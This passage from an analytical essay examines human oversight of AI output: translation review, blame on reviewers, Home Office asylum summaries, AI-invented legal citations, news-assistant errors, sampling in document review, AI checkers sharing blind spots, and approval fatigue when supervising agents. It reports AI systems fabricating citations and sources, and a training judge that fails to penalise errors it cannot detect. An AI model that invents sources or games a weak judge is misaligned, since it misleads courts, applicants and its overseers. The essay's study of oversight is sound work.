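Professional bodies also have an interest in their members' jobs. That is a reason to ask whether their arguments support using a human for every text or only for some, though it doesn't make them wrong. Their best argument from responsibility is probably that an outside translator is independent. If the police translate the witness statement with their own software, the people best placed to find a mistake may also be embarrassed by it, whereas an outside translator has a professional duty to report it. This supports giving the defence access to an independent translator even where the software is very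 good.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

Naming a human reviewer can make the assignment of responsibility less fair. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

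One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, so they had little practice for such an emergency. Under American rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

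The person nearest the accident doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and people mainly blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technician could not see the malfunction and that investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard about it. A translation reviewer is in a worse position, because she has both texts in front of her. Anyone who looks at the line about the knife after a wrongful conviction will think the mistake was obvious, even if the reviewer had forty statements to check that morning.

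Elish's evidence concerns public perceptions rather than legal liability, but formal blame can follow the same pattern. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, and the on-screen type showing which station was steering was so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong one was in control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on other destroyers.

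One reply is that these cases are objections to bad arrangements rather than to human responsibility as such. If the police gave the reviewer enough time, told her about the software's weaknesses and let her withhold a statement, her responsibility would match her control much better, though not perfectly, since even experienced translators miss serious errors. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should take account of how each one works when it assigns responsibility.

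A better reply is to separate the kinds of responsibility. The police force can bear the liability, while the reviewer answers for how she did the work. She would have to explain what she checked and why she accepted "he", but she wouldn't face ruin over an error that a careful colleague might also have missed.

### Approving the system

Green objects that requiring human oversight can make bad software easier to adopt. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect. The policies nevertheless reassure the public, so agencies can adopt flawed tools. When something goes wrong, agencies and suppliers can pass the blame to junior staff.

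He proposes replacing this with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that any planned human oversight will work. It would then have to publish the justification, and couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. An agency couldn't use a tool that is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, even with a human overseer.

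For the witness statement, the police would have to show how often their software guesses the subject of a sentence that lacks one, and how often reviewers notice the guess. A promise that an officer will look over every translation wouldn't be enough.

A case from Michigan illustrates Green's point, although Crootof and colleagues use it to show the danger of having no human involved. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a human had reviewed. Human review may not explain the whole difference, because the cases may have differed in other ways. But an agency could truthfully have advertised that humans reviewed its accusations even though almost half of them were false.

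Green's evidence applies only partly to translation. He writes mainly about algorithms that inform decisions about people, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, where the reviewer has no source text to check against. Qualified translators catch many errors, so the claim that people can't perform the oversight is too strong here. His demand for evidence still applies, because translators who catch many errors may still miss too many for a murder trial.

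Institutional approval also can't correct an individual statement. If the public approves the software in March and it wrongly inserts "he" in June, the defendant needs someone to check that line. Green's proposal therefore works best as a condition for using the software, alongside a right to an independent check when someone disputes a translation.

### Liability without a reviewer

If responsibility is what matters, an organisation could accept it without having anybody read each text. Manufacturers can be liable for a defective product that no employee inspected. The police force could likewise promise to compensate anyone harmed by its translations and appoint an officer to investigate complaints and explain what happened.

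This covers liability and much of answerability. It may also encourage the police to review the right texts, because they would lose money by releasing bad ones. But the incentive works only if victims find out. Let $e$ and $c$ again be the rate of serious errors and the share that a reviewer catches, $h$ the average harm from an error in money, and $q$ the chance that the victim discovers the error and proves it. If compensation equals the harm, reviewing a statement prevents harm worth $e\,c\,h$ on average but saves the police only

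$$e\,c\,q\,h.$$

With invented figures of $e = 2\%$, $c = 60\%$ and $h = £50{,}000$, review prevents £600 of harm per statement. If only one victim in twenty can prove the error, review saves the police £30. A £100 review would be well worth it for society, but the police would lose £70 by paying for it.

Raising $q$ is an alternative to requiring review. The police could keep the original statement, tell the defence that software translated it, and pay for an independent translator on request. If one victim in five could then prove the error, review would save the police £120, giving them a financial reason to do it. People can't demand reasons for a mistake they don't know about, so the same measures would also make answerability work in practice.

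Compensation is also a poor substitute for prevention when someone has spent years in prison. This is a good reason to review witness statements before a trial, but its strength depends on how often the software makes mistakes and how many of them reviewers catch. It is therefore a version of the argument from machine error, and would not apply to software that never made mistakes.

### Deciding what the person is for

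Crootof and colleagues object to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice a weakness in an algorithm and add a human who is supposed to make up for it, but forget that the combination creates problems of its own, such as boredom and confusion about who is in control. Lawmakers also rarely specify what they want the person to do, which makes it impossible to tell whether adding one has worked. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or algorithms should make a given decision.

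They list nine roles a person might have, and one person can fill several. The table applies the roles to the witness statement and shows whether each would remain if machine translation were perfect.

| Role | What the person would do | Useful if the machine never erred? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Compare the English with the Korean and fix it | No |
| Resilience | Take over when the software breaks down | Yes, if it could still break down |
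| Justificatory | Explain the choice of words to the court | Yes, for disputed lines |
| Dignitary | Treat the witness and defendant as people who deserve human attention | Perhaps |
| Accountability | Accept liability or censure | Only for decisions about how to use the machine |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that a step has taken place | Perhaps, to certify which document the machine translated |
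| Friction | Slow the process down | Perhaps, if haste is a problem in itself |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Yes, though mainly for the translator |
| Interface | Help the witness to use the system | Probably |

Each role needs different conditions. For example, someone who explains the wording must be available to give evidence, while someone accountable for the statement must be able to stop it from going to court. Crootof and colleagues note that people appointed to correct errors often end up accountable as well, because they were the last people who could have changed the outcome. A police force can guard against this by stating in advance that it will pay for any error that remains after a proper check, and that the reviewer answers only for how she carried it out.

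## Summaries, document review and other information work

Police who receive an English translation of a Korean statement need somebody else to check it. A caseworker who receives an AI summary of an English transcript can check it herself, because she can read the original. A lawyer who gets a list of cases from a chatbot can do the same, as can someone who reads an AI answer about the news. But they usually lack the time. People use these tools to avoid reading the source, and a thorough check may require reading it.

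### When checking pays

In this section, let $c$ be the time a person needs to check an output, $p$ the chance that it needs repair, $f$ the time a repair takes, and $d$ the time she would need to do the work unaided. Using the software and checking the result is quicker on average only if

$$c + p f < d.$$

Suppose a caseworker needs 60 minutes to read an interview and summarise it. Software produces a draft with a page reference for each statement, so she can check the statements in 20 minutes. Three drafts in ten need a repair that takes 30 minutes. The average total is 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 29 minutes, about half her usual time. If the draft has no references and she has to spend 55 minutes rereading the whole file, the average total is 64 minutes, longer than writing the summary herself.

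The 20-minute check is also weaker, because page references help the caseworker confirm what the summary contains but don't lead her to what it leaves out. An applicant might mention once, on page 31, that soldiers came back for her brother. A summary without that line would look complete, because every summary omits most of its source. The caseworker needs to know the rest of the transcript to tell whether the summary omits something important.

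Less careful checking also makes the software look better. A caseworker who skims lowers $c$ and finds fewer drafts to repair, which lowers the apparent $p$. If she doesn't check at all, both are zero and the software seems to save the full hour. A measured time saving therefore means little unless somebody also counts the remaining errors.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a large language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two of its offices. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first of two eight-week phases in 2024 and 45 in the second, with 15 others in each phase for comparison. They logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Going through a transcript took 23 minutes (32%) less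 with a summary, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The caseworkers reported their own times, and the Home Office had chosen the two offices because they were available.

Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way, so the average saving across all the summaries produced was about 21 minutes. The evaluation doesn't report how long the specialists' checks took. For the summaries to save time overall, the specialists would have had to compare each one with its transcript in less than 21 minutes, although caseworkers without a summary needed about 72 minutes just to go through the transcript. The summaries quite possibly saved no time once the specialists' work is included.

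The minister responsible, Norris (2026), said in a parliamentary answer, *Asylum*, that the tool came into use on 27 April 2026 and that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that the 23 minutes were spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves them only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead. This is mostly right, though a caseworker may read the transcript faster once she knows what a claim is about. Users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and a caseworker returning to an interview she conducted herself could reasonably save time by using it that way.

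Nobody measured how much of each transcript the caseworkers read. Those interviewed denied that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but most of the translators in the highlighting experiment also believed that highlights had not influenced them. Work pressure makes caseworkers less likely to read everything. In a survey of 252 caseworkers reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* by the chief inspector of borders and immigration (Tuckett, 2026), 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level.

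The pilot found no effect on the quality of decisions, but this is weak reassurance. The evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions the quality checkers sampled, and a small sample could easily miss a modest decline. The existing standard was also low, as inspectors calculated that only 54% of decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory.

After the rollout, the Home Office stopped checking every summary and checked only a few. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% of them. In a second round, they examined 56 summaries and failed 30. If only those 30 count as faulty, the failure rate across the 203 summaries is 15%.

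The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3% of the summaries, based on an estimated 70,000 cases. The accuracy of the measured error rate depends far more on the number of summaries checked than on their share of the total. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the 22% error rate is accurate to within about six percentage points, which is enough to reveal a serious problem. But checking such a small share leaves the other applicants unprotected. Even if the tool produced only half the estimated number of summaries, caseworkers would have received several thousand unflagged faulty ones.

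The test is also weakest on omissions. According to a Home Office statement that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists find it useless for getting oriented in a case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail on that score alone. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary, so the 9% and the 22% don't measure quite the same thing.

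The applicant is the person most likely to notice an omission, since she knows what she said. But the Home Office doesn't tell applicants that AI has summarised their interviews. Showing them the summary would be an easy check for those who read English, but others would need a translation, with the risks that involves. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reported in October that the borders inspectorate was considering an investigation. The Home Office replied that caseworkers make the decisions and that it would publish updated evaluations.

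### Sources that don't exist, and sources that don't agree

Checking a citation can mean three things. Checking that the source exists takes seconds. Searching it for a quotation takes a little longer. Finding out whether it supports the claim requires reading some or all of it.

Courts have had the most trouble with invented citations, which are the easiest errors to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. By December 2025 it held about 712 rulings, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184.

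Many of these rulings concern people who represented themselves, but those involving lawyers are a better test of oversight because lawyers are qualified, professionally answerable and at risk of punishment. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from the legal software vendor Vaquill, counts 14 American rulings involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Each of these lawyers was a human in the loop in the strictest sense, since the brief needed a signature before it could go to the court.

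Checking would also have been worthwhile. If a brief cites 20 cases and each takes a minute to look up, $c$ is 20 minutes, compared with perhaps a day of research without AI. The condition shows when a check is worth making, but lawyers can still skip the check and leave others to deal with the errors. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that an Alabama lawyer had to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000 for the time they spent dealing with fabrications.

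The database can't show how often lawyers fail to check. It omits both properly checked briefs and invented cases that nobody noticed, and the number of AI-assisted briefs is unknown. Some of the increase probably reflects wider use of AI and more suspicious judges. But the problem is common enough that courts have started to require proof of checking. In *Parker v. Labat*, decided in January 2026, a federal court in Georgia ordered a lawyer to attach to every future filing a sworn statement that the lawyer had "personally checked all citations and quotations".

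Software is probably a better remedy for invented cases, because it can look up every citation, while people get tired or forget. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider having courts do this. Looking up citations wouldn't solve the harder problems, though. For *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, an Arizona case from the same month, Charlotin's database lists three invented cases, five false quotations and six misrepresentations of what cases said. A tool that only checked whether cases exist would have found only the three invented ones. Connecting a chatbot to a legal database doesn't solve this either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

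AI-written text can cite real sources that don't support its claims. Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 articles from its programmes through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178, and about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month of summer 2025 checking them. The organisation's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist. More than two-thirds contained claims that did not appear in the real, relevant-looking sources cited for them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

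Here $c + pf$ exceeded $d$. Staff had to find each source, read it and look for a fact that often wasn't there, and then most articles needed major repairs. The staff concluded that checking such articles took far longer than researching and writing them would have. The finding covers only articles that the detector caught, from newcomers who pasted chatbot text into Wikipedia in 2025 or earlier, so it can't be used as an estimate for careful editors or newer systems. The Open Knowledge Association's paid translators, by contrast, started from existing articles with citations, and spending nine hours on each was often worthwhile.

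Wiki Education responded by mostly removing AI text instead of repairing it. From the second half of 2025, Pangram scanned newcomers' edits almost immediately, and staff removed the text it flagged from live articles. An instructor could restore a passage by finding its facts in the cited sources, so the checking fell to those who wanted to keep the text. Only 5% of participants added AI text to live articles, compared with the 25% Wiki Education had expected from earlier trends. That projection may have been too high, and Pangram's makers donated the service, but the approach avoided most of the month-long clean-up.

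### Answers about the news

People who read AI answers about the news have the least reason to check them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the assistants 30 common questions in 14 languages in May and June 2025, telling them to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

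The broadcasters' journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims that the cited page didn't support. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers and the other three assistants in 30% to 37%, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any one product. Some ratings may be harsh, because the broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers and their journalists knew, or at least could have guessed from the style, which assistant had written each answer.

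In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round appears to have followed. The latest figures are for assistants that are more than a year old.

A reader who wants to check an assistant's answer about an earthquake has to open the article it cites. This takes about as long as reading the article without the assistant, so $c$ is close to $d$ and the assistant saves no time. It can save time when the reader can check the answer at a glance or when errors are rare. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing.

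The broadcasters' study was itself an audit after release, and it could show developers which products and questions caused the most trouble.

### Sorting a million documents

Lawsuits provide the best example of people overseeing a machine without reading most of what it handles. In American civil cases, each side has to give the other the relevant documents it holds, which may mean searching millions of emails. Law firms used to have teams of lawyers read them one by one. In technology-assisted review, software does most of the sorting:

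1. Lawyers read some of the documents and mark each as relevant or not.
2. Software learns from these decisions and ranks or classifies the rest.
3. Lawyers mark more documents, often those the software is least sure about or ranks highest, and it learns again.
4. When further rounds change little, lawyers read a random sample of the documents the software has rejected, to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

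Results are measured by recall, the share of all relevant documents that the process finds, and precision, the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared technology-assisted and manual review in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011), using data from a public research competition. Technology-assisted review had an average recall of 77% and precision of 85%, compared with 59% and 32% for manual review. People working with the software had to read only about 2% of the documents.

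The comparison covered only five search topics and the work of two strong teams, one of them from Cormack's own university, so it shows what the method can achieve but not that every firm will get the same results. It still seriously weakened the assumption that reading everything is safest. Lawyers who read thousands of dull emails get tired, and they disagree about what counts as relevant.

In 2012, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, became the first judge to approve computer-assisted document review in a published opinion, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. The case involved about three million emails, and the plan included checking a random sample of 2,399 rejected documents. In 2015, Peck wrote in another case that courts would let a party use the method if it wanted to. Courts had only ever required a search to be reasonable and proportionate to the case, not to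 find every document.

An invented example shows how the sample works. Software selects 100,000 of a million emails, and lawyers who read them find 20,000 relevant ones. They then read 2,400 of the 900,000 rejected emails at random and find 12 that are relevant, or 0.5%. That suggests about 4,500 relevant emails among the rejected ones, so estimated recall is

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 4{,}500} \approx 82\%.$$

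Because 12 is a small number, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 90%. The lawyers have read 102,400 emails instead of a million. If they had found none in the sample, the rule of three would have given a likely maximum of about 1,100 missed.

This works because the court cares about the share of relevant documents found, and one missing email among thousands usually changes little. But lawyers commonly read each document that may contain confidential legal advice, because disclosing even one can do serious damage, and the other side can't easily forget what it has read.

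### What language models change

Older document review systems learned from lawyers' decisions about hundreds or thousands of documents. With an LLM, lawyers can describe what makes a document relevant, and the model applies that description to each document and gives a reason for its choice. Lawyers can start sooner and correct a misunderstanding by rewriting one sentence.

The test at the end needs no change, since it measures what was missed regardless of how the documents were sorted. But lawyers have to draw a fresh sample for it. If they keep rewriting their instructions until the model does well on documents they have already read, its score there will overstate how well it does on the rest. The people who read the final sample shouldn't see the model's reasons first, because a persuasive reason could anchor their judgement.

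LLMs also write summaries and answer questions about a collection. This work is harder to test by sampling than decisions about whether an email is relevant, because a summary has no single correct version. A hospital or ministry could come closer to measuring recall by having specialists read a random sample of transcripts and list the important facts in each before counting how many appear in the summary. This would take specialists longer per transcript than the Home Office's marking form probably does, but it would detect omissions directly.

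British police may soon use both kinds of tool. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announces plans to let officers use AI to sort and summarise evidence, and puts the average fraud case at more than four million documents. Nobody could read that many carefully, so some machine sorting seems unavoidable. But in a criminal case, unlike a lawsuit over money, one email may clear the defendant. A search that finds 82% of the relevant documents could be excellent overall and still miss that email. Sampling would need to be combined with a check specific to the case, such as letting the defence propose its own searches of the rejected material.

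### Choosing what to check

Whether to check every item depends mainly on how much damage one bad item can do, how long a check takes compared with the work, and whether there are enough similar items for an error rate to be meaningful.

| Task | Suitable check | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in a court brief | Every citation, with software for the first pass | There are few, and one invented case can mislead the court |
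| Asylum interview summary | The decision-maker reads the transcript; specialists sample summaries to monitor the tool | One omitted fact can decide a claim |
| Relevant emails in a lawsuit | A random sample of rejected emails | The court wants a reasonable share of a very large number |
| Evidence in a criminal case | Sampling, plus searches by the defence | The volume is too large to read, but one document can matter |
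| Encyclopedia article drafted by a chatbot | Neither; write it from the sources | Checking takes longer than writing |
| Casual question about the news | Usually neither | Checking takes as long as reading the article, and an error seldom does much harm |

Sampling can also test whether item-by-item review is working. A law firm that requires its lawyers to check every citation could have someone recheck a few briefs each month, so that the firm, rather than a judge, discovers when a lawyer has signed without checking.

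An organisation can change some of these conditions. The designers of the asylum tool left out references to the transcript during the pilot to keep the software simple, and some caseworkers said this was why it saved them little time. Adding references would let a caseworker confirm a doubtful statement in a minute instead of searching fifty pages. She would still have to read the transcript to learn what the summary had left out, so the Home Office should subtract that reading time when it calculates how much time the tool saves.

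## Autonomous systems and the limits of human review

A caseworker who reads the whole interview transcript protects the applicant from a bad summary, but the claim has to wait until she has finished. Any review before use causes this kind of delay, so requiring approval removes the main advantage of an autonomous system, which is that nobody has to wait for a person.

Suppose a Korean-speaking patient messages the hospital at 2 a.m. to ask whether she can take a painkiller with her new tablets. An AI system could translate the question, look up the hospital's guidance and reply in Korean within a minute. If a qualified reviewer has to approve the reply first, she won't get it until 9 a.m. The reviewer might catch a dangerous mistake, or might leave her in pain for seven hours even though the reply was correct.

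Faster software doesn't shorten the wait for human review. If a hospital's system drafts 100 replies an hour and its reviewer can check 20, the backlog grows by 80 an hour. Doubling the system's speed makes it grow by 180 an hour. The hospital has to hire more reviewers or let some replies go out unchecked.

### A trillion words a month

Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, according to a figure that Google gave on the service's twentieth anniversary in spring 2026 and that Realtid reported. Assume that one person can review 100,000 words a month, or about 5,000 every working day. Full review would then take

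$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{5}} = 10^{7}$$

people, or ten million. Between them they would have to cover nearly 250 languages. Most users would probably also object to a stranger reading their messages.

A fairer calculation would count only high-stakes text, since few people propose reviewing every menu and holiday message. If 1% of the text were high-stakes, reviewing it would take 100,000 people, and if 0.1% were, it would take 10,000. The true share is unknown, and high-stakes text is hard to identify. For example, "Take two and wait an hour" could come from a recipe or a medicine label. Only software could sort text at this scale, so even if a rule required humans to review every high-stakes translation, software would select those translations without human review.

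A hospital doesn't have this difficulty, because it knows what its leaflets are for. If it produces 50 Korean leaflets a week, each 300 words long, a reviewer working at the same pace can check them in three days. The trillion words are a good reason not to require review of everything that people translate, but the hospital should still have its leaflets reviewed.

### Translation, checking and repair by different models

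Developers hope to avoid the wait for human review by having AI systems do the checking too. In a typical pipeline, one model translates, another looks for errors and a third repairs them. François Yvon told the BBC that he expects such systems to be the next step, though he doubts that systems based on probability can become fully reliable. He thinks the real breakthrough will be systems that can also indicate when they are uncertain.

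Wang and Wu (2026), in *Diagnose, Then Repair*, describe a pipeline of this kind that they tested at Amazon on shopping texts, translated from English into six languages:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates a segment.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 compares the translation with the source and lists each error, with its place, type, severity and a suggested correction. To help it, the software retrieves similar segments from Amazon's earlier translations.
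3. Another model corrects the listed errors and leaves the rest of the text alone.

The last step is restricted because a model told only to improve a translation tends to rewrite parts that were already correct. Checking and repair took a median of 11 seconds per segment, and about a minute in the slowest 5% of cases. That is too slow for a conversation but much faster than waiting for a person.

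For German, the best repair model raised the COMET score from 86.4 to 89.9, compared with 89.4 when Claude Opus 4.5 did both the checking and the repair. Separate models also did better for Chinese and Spanish, but the single model did slightly better for French, Italian and Japanese. Most of the German gain came from the retrieved examples; without them, the score rose by only 0.2 points. The reference translations came from Amazon's archive, so part of the improvement may reflect closer agreement with the company's usual wording. The Italian and Japanese scores fell below those of the unedited drafts on a version of COMET that doesn't use reference translations.

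More checking didn't reliably help. Wang and Wu gave 4,031 repaired German segments to seven models and asked whether any errors remained. Each model flagged between 5% and 32% of the segments. When the models then made a second round of repairs, five lowered the average score, one left it unchanged and one raised it slightly. A hospital that released every leaflet its AI checker accepted would get very different results depending on which checker it bought.

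### Better wording, but not always better meaning

Human judgements of AI post-editing are more informative than automatic scores, and some are very favourable. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, 2026), three professional translators ranked five Korean versions of 886 English segments from news, fiction and social media. The two versions that GPT-4o-mini post-edited had average ranks of 2.2 and 2.4, where 1 is best. Human post-editing averaged 2.6 and a human reference translation 3.3. The remaining version, apparently the raw machine draft, came last at 4.5.

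GPT-4o-mini was small and cheap even when it was new, so this is strong evidence that software can do much of a post-editor's ordinary work between English and Korean. But a ranking doesn't show how many serious errors each version contained, and Kim and Kim found that most of the AI edits changed the phrasing.

A much larger evaluation, *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), measured wording separately from meaning. LLMs revised their own translations of fiction, and professional translators assessed more than a million words in seven language pairs. Given a simple instruction to improve the text, all four models raised their overall scores. Fluency, style and terminology improved for every model, but accuracy improved for only the weakest and fell slightly for the other three.

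A smaller comparison looked at one model's drafts and revisions. When translators preferred one version for accuracy, they chose the revision for 37 of 40 Spanish passages but only 14 of 27 German ones. Revision can therefore correct meaning, but not reliably.

Tan and colleagues also found that when a model revised its own draft, its original uncertainty about a word predicted no better than chance whether it would change that word. When a weak model revised a strong model's drafts, the average score from an AI judge fell from 85.7 to 75.9.

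A repair step that polishes the Korean but still leaves out the "not" removes the awkward phrases that might have made a later reviewer suspicious. A hospital that adds such a step should measure again what share of errors its reviewers catch, because the remaining errors may be harder to see.

### Machines that find more errors than an expert

AI systems seem better at finding errors than at repairing them. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Russian technology company Yandex, three professional linguists marked the errors in 600 English–Russian translations. The study used two linguists' marks as the standard and measured how many of the major errors the third linguist and various AI judges also marked.

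| Who looked for errors | Major errors found | Cost per 10,000 segments |
|---|---|---|
| One professional linguist | 65.3% | $48,920 |
| GPT-5.4, once | 74.7% | $85 |
| One model three times, results merged | 78.7% | – |
| Three different models, results merged | 82.0% | $1,720 |

About 71% of the errors that the three merged models called major matched one the experts also considered major, compared with 65% for the linguist, so the models did not achieve this result by marking everything.

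This result seriously challenges the claim that only a person can check a translation. If it held for medical Korean, a ward with one tired reviewer could do better to use the software, which costs about 17 cents a segment. But the test used two other experts' markings as its standard, so it didn't penalize missing an error that both experts had missed. The marked words also only had to overlap to count as a match, so a match doesn't prove that the software understood what was wrong.

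The results were weaker in some other languages. For English into Italian, where annotators had marked far fewer errors, only about one in ten of the merged models' marks matched one of theirs, compared with about one in five of a second human annotator's marks. Popov and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested few types of language and hardly any languages with little training data.

Checkers still have many errors to find. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), a report on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, describes a human evaluation of one strong system's translations of texts from the 2026 WMT competition. Annotators found at least one major error in 24% of the segments across nine languages, and in 19% of the Korean ones. Competition texts are harder than most leaflets, but a hospital couldn't release output like this without some check.

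### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A check catches fewer errors when the checker shares the translator's blind spots. Suppose a translation model leaves 200 serious errors in a large batch of leaflets. A checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the translator's misses 20% of them, leaving 40. Another checker, which shares many of the translator's blind spots, misses 70%, leaving 140.

Both checkers could have the same score in a test that used somebody else's errors. Let $s$ be the share of the translator's errors that come from a shared blind spot, and suppose the checker misses all of those and 20% of the rest. It then misses

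$$s + 0.2\,(1-s)$$

of the total, which is 70% when $s$ is 62.5%. In this example, 125 of the 200 errors are invisible to the checker, and it misses another 15 of the 75 it could have found. Adding more checkers of the same kind can remove only those 15.

| Checks before release | Errors left if blind spots are unrelated | Errors left if AI checkers share the translator's blind spots |
|---|---|---|
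| One AI checker | 40 | 140 |
| Two AI checkers | 8 | 128 |
| One AI checker and a person who catches half of what remains | 20 | 70 |

A mediocre human reviewer can be far more useful than a second AI checker, provided she doesn't have the same blind spots as the software. This may be the best current argument for keeping human reviewers. They don't need to be better than the software if they make different mistakes, though a fluent mistranslation can mislead both.

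Two models can miss the same errors because they learned from much the same text, or because one is a copy of the other. When Cohere used the same model to translate, check and repair, the translations' average score from an AI judge rose only from 83.6 to 84.4, and they used the required terminology slightly less often. The gain could have been small because the model missed its own errors, or because the judge found little wrong with the first drafts.

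In the Yandex study, merging the outputs of three different models found 3.3 percentage points more of the major errors than merging three runs of one model. This suggests that variety helps a little. Neither study directly measured how often a checker missed the errors of a translator built on the same model.

Weak AI judges can also make a system worse during training. In one training stage, Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere rewarded their model when an AI judge approved of its translations. Quality fell in a few languages with little training data, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages, and they had to add another stage to repair the damage. This kind of training doesn't penalize errors that the judge can't detect.

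For a hospital, a different kind of check could be more independent of the AI translator than another LLM would be. The language identification program caught Russian texts that quality estimation software had accepted as Kazakh, because it identified the language instead of judging quality. A program that compares doses and intervals has the same advantage. To find out whether its AI checker tends to miss the errors its translator makes, the hospital would need qualified reviewers to collect real translation errors and then count how many the checker catches. Planted errors wouldn't show this, because the translator didn't make them.

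### Supervising an agent

An AI agent can act on a text as well as produce one. It might translate a patient's discharge instructions, book the follow-up appointment they mention, and send the patient the translation and the appointment details. The hospital could require staff to approve each step, but they might then receive a dozen requests for one patient, many of them trivial.

The best figures on how people handle permission requests come from programming, where agents edit files and run commands. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of these requests. It described the problem as approval fatigue and built software to make some of the decisions instead.

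A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If only one request in 200 is harmful, someone who judged every request perfectly would approve 99.5% of them. To find out whether people are reading requests carefully or approving them out of habit, an organisation would have to insert some harmful requests, with the requested actions disabled, and see how many people refuse them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

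Giving up step-by-step approval may be sensible when supervising a programming agent, because a programmer can read the code, run tests and usually undo a mistake. But a nurse who doesn't read Korean can't spot errors as an agent writes to patients in Korean, and nobody can undo a message that a patient has already acted on. The figures are also Anthropic's own, and people who like working this way are more likely to become experienced users. The figures show that people gladly give up step-by-step approval, but not that doing so is safe in a hospital.

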